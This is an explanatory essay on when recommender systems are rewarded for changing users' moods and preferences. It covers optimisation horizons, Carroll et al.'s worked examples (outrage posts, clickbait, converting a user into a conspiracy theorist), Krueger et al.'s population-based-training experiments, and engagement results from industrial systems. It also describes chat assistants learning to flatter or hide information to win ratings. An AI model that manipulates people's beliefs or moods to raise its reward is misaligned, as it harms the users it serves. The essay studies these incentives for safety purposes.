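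Retraining can extend the effect. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining the predictor on the sessions it produces amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure, which estimates the long-term value of each choice under the current policy, then switches to the choices with the highest estimates. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system reaches the same policy as one that plans over the whole session. They conclude that such a system's effective horizon may be the longest one in the metrics it optimises. They add that in practice accurate estimates are hard to get, the environment changes, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations for variety.

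Ratings give content more time than clicks do to affect the person responding, though they may seem safer because people can think before they give them. A survey at the end of a video measures the opinion of someone who has just watched it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with chat assistants, where people compare complete answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. An assistant may then learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. An answer of several paragraphs can count as one step, and its early paragraphs can affect how the reader judges the later ones.

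The framework of Everitt and colleagues can treat an entire policy, the largest possible step, as one decision, even if the policy then chooses posts for a year. If the policy changes a user's preferences in March and this brings more clicks in June, both effects follow from that one decision. Their theorem about single decisions therefore also applies to systems that plan far ahead. Carroll and colleagues cite Everitt and colleagues' work as giving an example with a horizon of one step, but the recommender diagram has one step only because it counts a whole series of posts as one decision. If an engineer modelled each post as a separate decision, the same interaction would have many steps.

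### The objection that every click passes through the mind

A critic could object that the definition finds an incentive almost everywhere. Before people click on a post they normally notice it, understand it and become curious about it, and the post causes all of this. We can replace mood with curiosity in the diagram and still have a complete path:

post → curiosity → click

Suppose a preview of a whale documentary makes people curious, and 30% of them click on it. Only 5% would click if the preview left them uninterested, as an alternative post would have done. The recommender then has an instrumental control incentive on curiosity, which adds 0.25 to the click probability, the same amount that agitation added for the outrage post. The definition therefore applies equally to ordinary interest and induced anger.

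This objection is correct about the mathematics. It also shows that the arrow from posts to clicks in the recommender diagram is less direct than it looks, because every click except an accidental tap passes through the user's mind. The modeller chose to show only opinions separately, so the arrow stands for all the user's other mental responses.

The usual reply is that designers have to make such a choice. They must name the variables that the system shouldn't use as a means of getting clicks, and the definition can then show whether the task rewards the system for affecting them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily have bad results. The paper gives five reasons why specifying a reward may fail or be unwise:

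- There may be no acceptable ranking of the possible values, as with users' political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The system may be able to disable the penalty for bad behaviour.
- The law may forbid the reward, for example if it would encourage market manipulation.
- The designers may want the system to stay within a limited role, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

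The paper also applies this distinction to a simulated recommender. It treats users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty (how often they use the service), on the grounds that building loyalty by providing a good service is acceptable.

This reply answers the charge of triviality, but it requires someone to decide which influence is objectionable before the analysis begins. That decision can be difficult even for loyalty. People may return to a service because it is good or because they have formed a habit they regret, and a measure of how often they return doesn't distinguish the two.

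It is also hard to decide how finely to divide the variables. If "mood" includes both anger and curiosity, a designer who forbids the system to use mood also forbids much of what makes a good post worth opening. Forbidding the use of every mental state would leave almost no way to get a click. A narrower rule against inducing anger requires a way to tell anger from excitement or concern, which a click log doesn't provide.

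Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to control one variable has little practical value if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a designer might stop the system from gaining clicks by making users angry, but still allow it to gain them by exciting users in general. If the posts that excite people most also make them angry, the system may still choose those posts.

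The system may also affect a delicate variable by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a variable "stable" if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. It hypothesises that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions, but it says that stability is hard to prove.

Once the designer has named a variable, experiments can identify the effect that passes through it over one time step, but longer sequences require further assumptions, according to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. In the two-post example, an experiment could measure the effect through mood by setting users' moods separately from the post. In a longer sequence, the first post may also affect whether the user stays on the app, which affects both later clicks and later mood. To isolate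 the effect through mood, we would then have to know what happens when the same user stays for one part of the calculation and leaves for another, and no experiment can produce that combination.

### Passing moods and lasting preferences

Influence can also differ in how long it lasts. Carroll and colleagues think that temporary states and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in what a person values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but it would be odd to conclude that they now value breakfast less. However, Carroll and colleagues say that current methods of learning what people want from their behaviour can't reliably separate temporary states and beliefs from preferences, and clicks have the same limitation.

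A one-step objective can reward a change in the user even if the change lasts only until the system records the feedback. Suppose one post causes a flash of anger that fades within a minute, and another gives the user a lifelong interest. If both get the same number of clicks, they receive the same score. Carroll and colleagues suggest one way to model the training of chat assistants, which assumes that people return to the same initial state before each new answer. No effect carries over between answers in this model, but an answer that flatters the reader can still get a better rating.

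The kinds of change that training could plausibly reward therefore depend on what happens between the system's choice and the end of the feedback.

| What counts as one step | Feedback | Changes that could be rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| A headline | Click | Attention, curiosity, a false expectation about the article |
| An article or video | Comment, watch time or rating | The above, plus mood and beliefs about the subject |
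| A page or session | Total clicks or watch time | The above, plus moods and interests that carry over between items |
| A policy used for months | Total engagement | All of these, plus preference shifts |

The table is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and its boundaries are not strict. A headline about a medical discovery could inspire a student to change their choice of career. But a system that counts only the click on the headline gains nothing if that change lasts beyond the click, so the change is a side effect. Clickbait, which wins a click by creating a false expectation, is a more typical result of optimising for a single interaction.

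Carroll and colleagues argue that if a type of influence takes at least N steps, a system with a shorter horizon can't carry it out during training. Training is therefore less likely to reward preference shifts that build up slowly, but the number of steps depends on how the designers divide the interaction. Suppose a person has to watch twenty videos about a topic to acquire a lasting taste for it. A system that scores each video separately would need a horizon of at least twenty steps to learn to create this taste, whereas a system that chooses and scores a whole evening of videos at once could learn to do so with a horizon of one step.

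## How the incentive changes with a longer horizon

Researchers disagree about whether a shorter optimisation horizon makes a recommender less likely to change people. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue that a myopic learner has no incentive to cause a shift in its own data, because the shift could improve only its future performance, which a myopic learner doesn't optimise. Everitt et al. and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* both give examples in which a single decision is enough to create the incentive. In a 2019 talk about reinforcement learning at YouTube, Minmin Chen suggested that a longer horizon can remove some incentives.

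Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It allows training to reward kinds of influence that take many steps. It gives the system time to recover the engagement it loses while changing the user. It also includes later losses from influence that a short horizon leaves out. The first two effects make influence more likely to be optimal, and the third makes it less likely.

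The three positions therefore concern different kinds of influence. Krueger and colleagues consider a change that comes after the feedback the system counts, while in the one-step examples the change comes before it. Chen's case was clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses them later.

The first effect applies to slow changes, such as the taste that takes twenty videos to acquire. A myopic system may still produce such changes by accident, but its training doesn't reward them.

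### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll and colleagues call their model, in which each cognitive state has its own reward function, a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the transition function gives the probability of the person's next cognitive state as well as that of the next external state. The model doesn't specify which version of the person should evaluate each recommendation. One possible choice is the real-time reward, in which the person evaluates each action from the state they are in when the system takes it:

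R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

Here a₀ is the first action, θ₀ is the user's cognitive state when the system takes it, and the sum has one term for each step in the horizon. Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement-learning recommenders implicitly maximise this quantity, because each click depends on the user's state at that moment.

The correspondence is approximate. It assumes, for example, that the system's record of a user is detailed enough to reveal their cognitive state, which wasn't true of the two students with identical click histories. It also assumes that people in the same state change in the same way.

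The state θ₀ is the user's state before the first recommendation has had any effect. With a horizon of one step, real-time reward therefore matches the version of the two-post example in which the outrage post agitates people only after they decide whether to click, so the system gains nothing from agitating them.

### Influence that takes time to pay

Extra steps can make it worthwhile for a system to influence a user. In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His evaluations are as follows.

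| | Bob in his original state | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Show a conspiracy theory | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Showing him a theory makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. If he starts in his original state, the total real-time rewards are:

| Horizon | Always show theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
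| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |

No mixture of the two actions does better at these horizons, so converting Bob becomes optimal when the horizon reaches three steps. The values above support the threshold given in the main text of Carroll and colleagues' paper, but two tables in its appendix conflict with it. One lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon, and the other has the system start doing so at a horizon of two steps.

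Converting Bob is optimal only if the interaction lasts long enough for the later gains to exceed the initial loss. Recommending the first theory gives the system a reward of −100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, a loss of 110. Each later theory gives a reward of 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90, so the system needs at least two later steps to recover the loss. If the interaction never ends and later rewards count for less, converting Bob is optimal when the discount factor is above 0.55.

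The calculation does not include whether the change is good for the person. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She dislikes being nudged while she is tired but wants it once she has energy. A system that maximises real-time reward starts nudging her at a horizon of three steps, the same horizon at which it starts converting Bob.

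If Bob evaluates everything from the state he ends up in, the initial penalty disappears, so a system scored this way converts him immediately even with a one-step horizon. A system trained on real-time reward needs a horizon two steps longer for the same influence to increase its total reward.

The two-post example with delayed agitation has a lower threshold. The calm post is the better choice at one step, but with a horizon of two, showing the outrage post twice earns

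0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75

compared with 0.60 for two calm posts. These are the totals from the earlier page of two posts, where the system chose both at once. Here it chooses them one at a time but counts both clicks. The first outrage post costs 0.05 of a click and the second gains 0.20, so a single later step repays the cost four times over.

This assumes that everyone stays agitated until the next post. Suppose instead that the agitation lasts that long for only a share m of users. Each outrage post after the first then earns 0.25 + 0.25m on average. If the system can't observe anyone's mood, n outrage posts earn more than n calm posts when

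(n − 1)(0.25m − 0.05) > 0.05

When half the users stay agitated, showing outrage posts still produces more engagement than showing calm ones over a horizon of two steps. When 30% do, the horizon must be at least four steps. At 20% or below, outrage never produces more engagement, however long the horizon, because the outrage posts after the first get no more engagement than calm ones.

A longer horizon can even reward influence that the person would reject in every state. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state. Once influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, and a system with a one-step horizon chooses it. With a two-step horizon, influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, compared with 10 for doing nothing twice.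 At longer horizons, the system influences the person at every step except the last. A feed would have this structure if one kind of post always got fewer clicks than the alternative but left people more likely to click on whatever came next.

Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt real-time reward as an objective. The sum counts 25 points from the influenced person as worth more than 5 points from the original one, but it isn't obvious that evaluations made in different states are comparable. A recommender that adds up clicks makes the same comparison because it counts every click equally.

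### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. Their Theorem 1 applies to a simplified model with these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one.
- The system can move the person to the other state only by taking a particular influence action in a particular external state, which it is able to reach.
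- Once the person has changed, they can't change back.

The theorem compares long-run averages of real-time reward per step. Suppose some policy satisfies

average after influence − best average without influence > ε

where ε is a positive number. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise real-time reward influence the person.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows the policy that does well afterwards. The route has a fixed length, so taking it gives up a fixed amount of reward, C. After that, the policy's average reward per step is more than ε higher than that of any policy that never influences the person. Its lead after h further steps is roughly εh − C, which is positive once h exceeds C/ε.

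The assumptions make this argument exact. In a finite model without chance, a fixed policy must eventually repeat a cycle of states, so it has a long-run average reward. The reward from the first few steps doesn't affect that average, because its share of the total shrinks towards zero. Each policy without influence therefore falls behind at some horizon, and Carroll and colleagues use the largest of these horizons to cover all such policies.

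The theorem doesn't give a minimum length for the horizon. Suppose changing a user loses the system two clicks at first and then gains it 0.01 of a click per recommendation. The system must make more than 200 further recommendations for the change to produce a net gain in clicks. This might take a few days with a frequent user and several months with an occasional one.

The assumption that people can't change back is also strong. Bob's example doesn't satisfy it, because he returns to his original state when the system stops. Influencing him is still worthwhile, since each new theory both keeps him a believer and earns 100. But a system may have to keep giving up engagement to maintain a change, as it does when agitation fades between posts. If it gives up more engagement than the change adds, the theorem's condition fails and a longer horizon needn't create an incentive.

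### Costs that come later

Clickbait has the opposite timing, with the gain first and the loss later. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. The click probabilities below are invented to illustrate the model.

| | Trusting user | Disillusioned user |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.30 | 0.10 |
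| Clickbait | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Suppose clickbait leaves the user disillusioned at the next step and news leaves them trusting. With a one-step horizon, the system shows a trusting user clickbait, which yields 0.40, rather than news, which yields 0.30. With a two-step horizon, starting with clickbait yields at most 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, while showing news twice yields 0.60. The system therefore has an incentive to start with news.

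Showing news at the second step doesn't bring the same later benefit, because the recommender counts no steps after it. News followed by clickbait earns 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, the highest possible total. At any longer fixed horizon, the best plan is also to show news until the final step and then clickbait, because the user's lost trust can no longer affect the total. Carroll and colleagues' table of optimal policies has the same exception for the last step.

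Whether the user sees that clickbait depends on how the system uses its horizon. If an engineer treats each session as a separate episode of ten items, the system shows clickbait as the tenth item. The user starts the next session disillusioned, but the effect on engagement falls in a different episode. If the system instead makes a new ten-step plan before every recommendation, clickbait is always the tenth step, and the system carries out only the first, which is news. Replanning this way avoids clickbait at any horizon longer than one step.

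Discounting can make clickbait worthwhile again even when the interaction never ends. In this example, showing clickbait once gains 0.10 now and loses 0.20 at the next step. If the discount factor is below 0.5, the discounted loss is less than 0.10, so the system benefits from showing clickbait.

Scoring by the user's final state also has a different effect here than it had on Bob. A user disillusioned by clickbait gives it 0.05, while a user who still trusts the feed gives news 0.30, so a one-step system scored this way shows news. Later feedback therefore encourages influence that people come to approve of and discourages influence they come to regret.

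The two definitions of an incentive also give different results for clickbait. With a horizon of one step, only the current click counts, and the user loses trust after making it. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on trust, and the loss is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive for influence, because the best policy changes the user compared with showing news, which they treat as inaction. With a longer horizon and replanning, the best policy shows news, so the incentive for influence disappears. But the system now has an instrumental control incentive on trust, because protecting the user's trust brings more future clicks.

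A longer horizon can mean that a harmful choice no longer maximises total clicks, but it can't remove the possibility of an instrumental control incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* analyses one decision in a longer sequence by assuming that later decisions follow the policy the system expects to use. In the resulting causal diagram, extending the horizon adds later clicks as utility nodes and removes no arrows. Any path from the decision through the user's mood or trust to a click therefore remains, and new paths may appear.

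A longer horizon doesn't teach a system to avoid a harm that never lowers the reward. Carroll and colleagues limit their argument to negative effects that the reward eventually reflects. For example, disillusioned users click less, so a system that looks far enough ahead can learn to avoid disillusioning them. But if a feed made people lonelier and lonely people used it more, a longer horizon would strengthen the incentive to make them lonely.

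### When a myopic learner doesn't act myopically

Krueger and colleagues tested whether training a system with a one-step horizon prevents slow influence, and found that it can fail to do so even when the reward is unchanged.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. An incentive is "revealed" if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance would predict. In these terms, a myopic objective hides the incentive to change users, and a different training method may reveal it.

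In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step and 1 less at the next. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, while one that looks ahead should cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a learner that cooperated was responding to an incentive it was supposed to ignore. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any action that gives up immediate reward for better conditions later, as a recommender might do by changing its users.

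Standard training almost always produced defection, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner still trained on immediate reward, but the selection process copied those doing well at the end of each interval. Learners that had cooperated earlier were doing better by then, so their parameters spread.

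A company might create a similar effect by running several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keeping the one with the most engagement. If one version happened to make its users more inclined to click, its engagement would rise and the company would be more likely to keep it. This is an inference from the test, which involved no users.

Population-based training led to cooperation even when selection took place after every step and was therefore based on only one step of reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner's choices are correlated over time. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably receiving the reward for that earlier choice.

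They found support for this explanation in a test of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. The test used no population and kept the discount factor at zero. In three of five runs, the learner continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. Defecting would have had the higher average reward if the learner had cooperated and defected equally often before each choice. But the learner tended to repeat itself, so its estimates gave extra weight to defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and to cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. The bandit that filled a page with two posts had a similar problem, because its choices affected the conditions in which it measured each post.

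Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to arrive. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level of standard training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The technique was much less effective in their simulated recommender.

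### Why no horizon is always safest

Carroll and colleagues classify each kind of influence at a given horizon as impossible, possible but not optimal, or optimal. In an appendix, they list twelve possible sequences of these conditions as the horizon grows. Some kinds of influence never become optimal, some become optimal and remain so, and others are optimal only for a limited range of horizons.

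In one constructed example, influencing the user takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. After that, the reward starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step, and the system can't stop once it has started. Inaction earns 1 at every step. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible, and with two to five steps it earns less in total than inaction. It is optimal for horizons of six to fifteen steps, but from sixteen onwards the falling rewards make it worse than inaction again. An engineer who tested horizons of three and twenty steps would find no incentive at either, and could wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

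Carroll and colleagues present the appendix's list as complete for sequences of up to four conditions, but it omits some possibilities. Suppose influence earns 2 at the first step, −5 at the second and 3 at every later step, while inaction earns 1 each time. Influence is then optimal for a horizon of one step, not for two to four, and again for five or more. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one. They regard repeated reversals as unlikely in practice, but the example disproves any rule that more foresight always helps or always harms.

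A real feed can influence people in several ways at once, so changing the horizon may replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon could reduce clickbait but let a system learn to create addictive habits. The click probabilities used above can produce a similar result. Suppose a system can show news, clickbait or outrage posts to a calm, trusting user. Agitated users click on clickbait with probability 0.40, and disillusioned users click on any post with probability at most 0.10. With a horizon of one step, the system shows clickbait, which yields 0.40. With a horizon of two, it shows outrage posts at both steps instead, because they yield 0.75, while news followed by clickbait yields 0.70.

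An engineer choosing a horizon therefore needs to know about the users as well as the algorithm: how quickly the content changes people, how much engagement the system loses in the meantime, how long the change lasts and whether later harm reduces engagement. Even one of these factors can decide the outcome. In the example with delayed agitation, a system with a horizon of three steps does better with outrage posts if half the users stay agitated until the next post, but better with calm posts if only a quarter do.

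## How far ahead real recommenders are trained to look

Some companies have trained recommenders on rewards that arrive days after a recommendation, while others count only the response to a single video. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own papers, which cover only a few firms and the systems those firms chose to write about.

### YouTube and Facebook

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe how YouTube used reinforcement learning to pick candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. Clicks and watch time provided the reward, and the system credited each recommendation with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. They report that live experiments showed a benefit to users' "long term satisfaction", but they measure satisfaction by signals such as clicks and watch time. They also note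 that preferences constantly shift. The system updates its estimate of the user as the history of recommended videos grows, which helps it keep up with changes in preferences, whether or not it caused them.

The learner couldn't try new policies freely, so it learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. The method gives a logged recommendation more weight if the new policy is likely to make it too, but doesn't reweight the recommendations that came afterwards, which keeps the estimates stable. So a video gets credit for the engagement that followed when older systems were choosing the later videos.

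This makes it harder to learn influence that needs a follow-up. In the version of the two-post example where agitation comes after the click, starting with an outrage post pays only if another one follows. Suppose the older system chose the second post at random and showed outrage with probability p. Over two steps, the log gives these average totals:

outrage first: 0.25 + 0.50p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.30p

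calm first: 0.30 + 0.25p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.60 − 0.05p

Two outrage posts are the best plan whatever the older system did, but starting with outrage looks better only if p is above about 43%. Retraining can correct this. If the new system can recognise agitated users, it will learn from the same log to show them outrage posts, which earn 0.50 instead of 0.20. Its own sessions that start with outrage will then earn 0.75, and once they are in the log, the next version can learn to start that way. Chen and colleagues collected new data every few hours.

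*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a method that also learns from logs, but its weights can cover several consecutive recommendations. In the example, a session with two outrage posts would gain weight as the new policy became more likely to show both. The recommender could then learn the two-step plan from the existing log.

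*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send notifications to people's phones. The previous system predicted clicks and other interactions and added up the predictions with fixed weights. The new one estimated the long-term value of sending each notification and of dropping it, and sent the notification if sending was better by a large enough margin. It was rewarded for interactions and activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification sent. The paper reports a significant improvement in activity, but gives neither its size nor the discount factor. A similar system, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from data that spanned several weeks.

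Horizon, the software behind both systems, includes a check that resembles the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive. It looks for a recorded feature of the state that depends on the system's actions and also predicts reward. If there is no such feature, Gauci and colleagues say, engineers can treat the problem as a bandit. In other words, reinforcement learning is worth the trouble only if the data suggest a path like this one:

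decision → recorded state → reward

The feature may be harmless, such as the number of notifications a person has received that day. The check also relies on prediction, so an apparent cause may be only a correlation. Still, a company could use its output to look for features of its users that the system might be rewarded for changing.

### Retention as a reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has trained a recommender to make people come back sooner. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, define the returning time T as the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next. The system tries to minimise

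T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ follows the current session and γ is 0.95. There is no discounting within a session. The gap after the fifteenth session counts about half as much as the gap after the first, which is roughly five days ahead for someone who opens the app three times a day and two weeks ahead for someone who opens it once. Training also rewards immediate watch time and interactions.

Eight models predict responses such as watch time, likes and comments. Whenever the app requests more videos, the learner sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. Because the learner doesn't choose videos directly, it can't plan a particular series of them to change someone's politics. But it could learn, for example, that a feed weighted towards comments brings some people back sooner than one weighted towards likes, and the reward doesn't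 depend on why they come back.

In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, looking further ahead helped a little. A basic version of the method brought back 60.1% of users the next day with γ = 0.9, compared with 59.6% with γ = 0. The company then ran the full method on a randomly chosen group of real users. After 100 days, this group opened the app 0.45% more often than the comparison group. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention had risen by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01% improvement in retention is statistically significant on short-video platforms.

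The advantage grew over those 100 days. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training, but it would also have grown if the recommender had gradually changed its users. Giving both groups the same recommender at the end of the test could separate these explanations, because any remaining difference would have to come from the users or from what the system had recorded about them. The paper reports no such comparison and no measure of preferences.

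A long horizon in the objective also doesn't guarantee that a system learns long-term effects. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign that something is wrong. Cai and colleagues left a standard reinforcement-learning method out of their live test because its training was unstable.

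### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, Kuaishou has been replacing parts of the usual retrieval and ranking sequence with generative recommenders, which produce a code for the next video much as a language model produces the next word. The company trains them with reinforcement learning, but this doesn't mean they are trained to look far ahead.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first learns to reproduce videos from past logs. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it generates 512 videos for each of a sample of users, and a second model gives each video a score based on the predicted chance of a click, a like, a long view and so on. The training signal for a video is

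(its score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes the recommender more likely to show videos with above-average scores and less likely to show the others. The formula excludes rewards from later videos, so the optimisation horizon is one video. Training can still reward a video for influencing the user within that horizon, for example by making them angry enough to comment on it.

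Kuaishou also fine-tunes the model on logged sessions after discarding the half with the shortest play time, which may train it to look slightly further ahead. If a session contains several videos, an early one that makes people watch the later ones for longer is more likely to stay in the training data. Fine-tuning could therefore reward this effect on later viewing, even though the reward formula doesn't include it.

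The first *OneRec* (2025) paper and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) report live tests on Kuaishou's video feeds. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) adds a slower reasoning process to the company's local-services recommender. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses predicted clicks to guide the model as it generates live-stream recommendations. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), tested on Kuaishou's Brazilian app Kwai, has separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos. Outside Kuaishou, *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace.

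| System | Live test | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | Kuaishou's main page, 1% of traffic | Watch time +1.68%; average view duration +6.56% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Two Kuaishou feeds, one week | Engagement up; views of new videos −44.7% and −36.7% |
| *OneReason Technical Report* | Kuaishou local services, 10 days | Revenue and impressions up |
| *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* | Kuaishou live streams, two weeks | Click-through rate +0.392%; watch time +0.689% |
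| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil, seven days | Usage time +0.37%; users retained on day 7 +0.19% |
| *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* | 1688 homepage, 15 days | Value of goods sold +3.4% |

All these outcomes are measures of engagement, traffic or sales. A shift in preferences could contribute to any of them, but so could a better match between the videos and what people already wanted.

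### Retraining and selection

A recommender can change its users even if nobody updates its model, and retraining on their clicks can amplify the change. But this retraining doesn't favour a model for having changed people. Engineers refit the model to its users' latest clicks in the same way whether it has agitated them or calmed them.

An outer loop, such as population-based training, compares several versions of a model after each has had time to affect its users, then copies the most successful. It can therefore favour a version because of its influence on users.

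A recommender can improve with retraining without gaining influence over its users. Facebook's notification system at first performed about as well as the one it replaced, then pulled ahead as the company retrained it each day on data from people who were receiving its notifications. Gauci and colleagues explain that a model trained on another system's log is inaccurate about actions the log doesn't contain, and new data corrects those errors. We might expect the same improvement if the notifications were teaching people to respond.

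Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of adding an outer loop on a learner that only makes predictions.

The learner guesses two numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. However, if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Otherwise, the first number is random with variance σ². A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from it at the next step, so it lowers the total over two steps if σ² is above 0.25. A learner that minimises only its current loss should never make that guess.

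Ordinary training kept the guesses close to zero, as intended. With population-based training, learners in large populations often made the bad guess that improved their later predictions. The problem was worse when selection happened more often, because the outer loop had more chances to copy the successful learners.

In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers replaced the copying step with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than one. Each still learned from its immediate reward, so the outer loop's longer period was enough to produce the long-term behaviour.

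Krueger and colleagues show how population-based training can preserve cooperation even when it selects on reward from a single step. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because of its earlier defection. If we continue the example, both soon earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

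### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows.

1. A user arrives. Types with greater loyalty to the service arrive more often.
2. The recommender predicts which type of article the user will click and uses its prediction to choose the top article.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
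4. That type of user becomes more loyal if they were interested in the top article, and their interest in similar articles grows.

After each change, the simulation rescales the interests of that type of user, so a growing interest in one topic reduces interest in the others. The recommender is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, so the simulation models Russell's concern about making people predictable more closely than it models a system that maximises clicks.

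The researchers trained twenty recommenders, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users. In some runs they trained the recommenders only on their users' clicks. In others they also applied population-based training, selecting recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison with twenty matched pairs of runs.

Users changed in both conditions, because the simulation makes any recommended topic more interesting to them. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Interests also ended up further from where they started. One type of user typically dominated the service after a few hundred steps.

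More accurate recommenders might change people more just because they predict clicks better, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with similar accuracy. Those trained with selection changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

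The size of the effect depends on an artificial model of people. The pattern held only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than users' interests did. The published equations are also a problem, because under them even a perfect predictor would be right only about 24% of the time. The experiments presumably used a rule that made users more predictable than the one in the paper.

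The simulation separates changes in individuals from changes in who uses the service. A news app's average reader could become more partisan because moderate readers left, even if nobody changed their mind. Both are auto-induced distributional shift and can make clicks easier to predict, but only a change in individuals is influence on the user state.

Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, also worked well in the prediction test, reducing bad guesses almost to the level of ordinary training. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce changes in users when combined with population-based training, and without that training it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think this is because the populations diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one group may suit the next badly. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* later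 used the same environment to test a different remedy.

### Live tests as an outer loop

Companies often choose between recommenders by running them on different groups of users. These tests could select for recommenders that influence users, but this is an inference. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect only in simulation, and companies' live tests measure changes in engagement without establishing whether influence caused them.

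Some industrial methods already resemble an outer loop. The comparison group in Kuaishou's retention test used the cross-entropy method, which tries many settings, keeps the best and generates new ones near them. Cai and colleagues say this method is widely used to find ranking weights. They also chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it performed better than other values, so this comparison determined how far ahead the system was trained to look.

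How companies assign users also affects whether a version benefits from changing its users. The 1688 test randomised by user and the Kwai test by device, so each version kept the same group throughout. If a version changed its users in a way that made them buy or watch more, its own results would improve. Context swapping instead passes that benefit to another learner.

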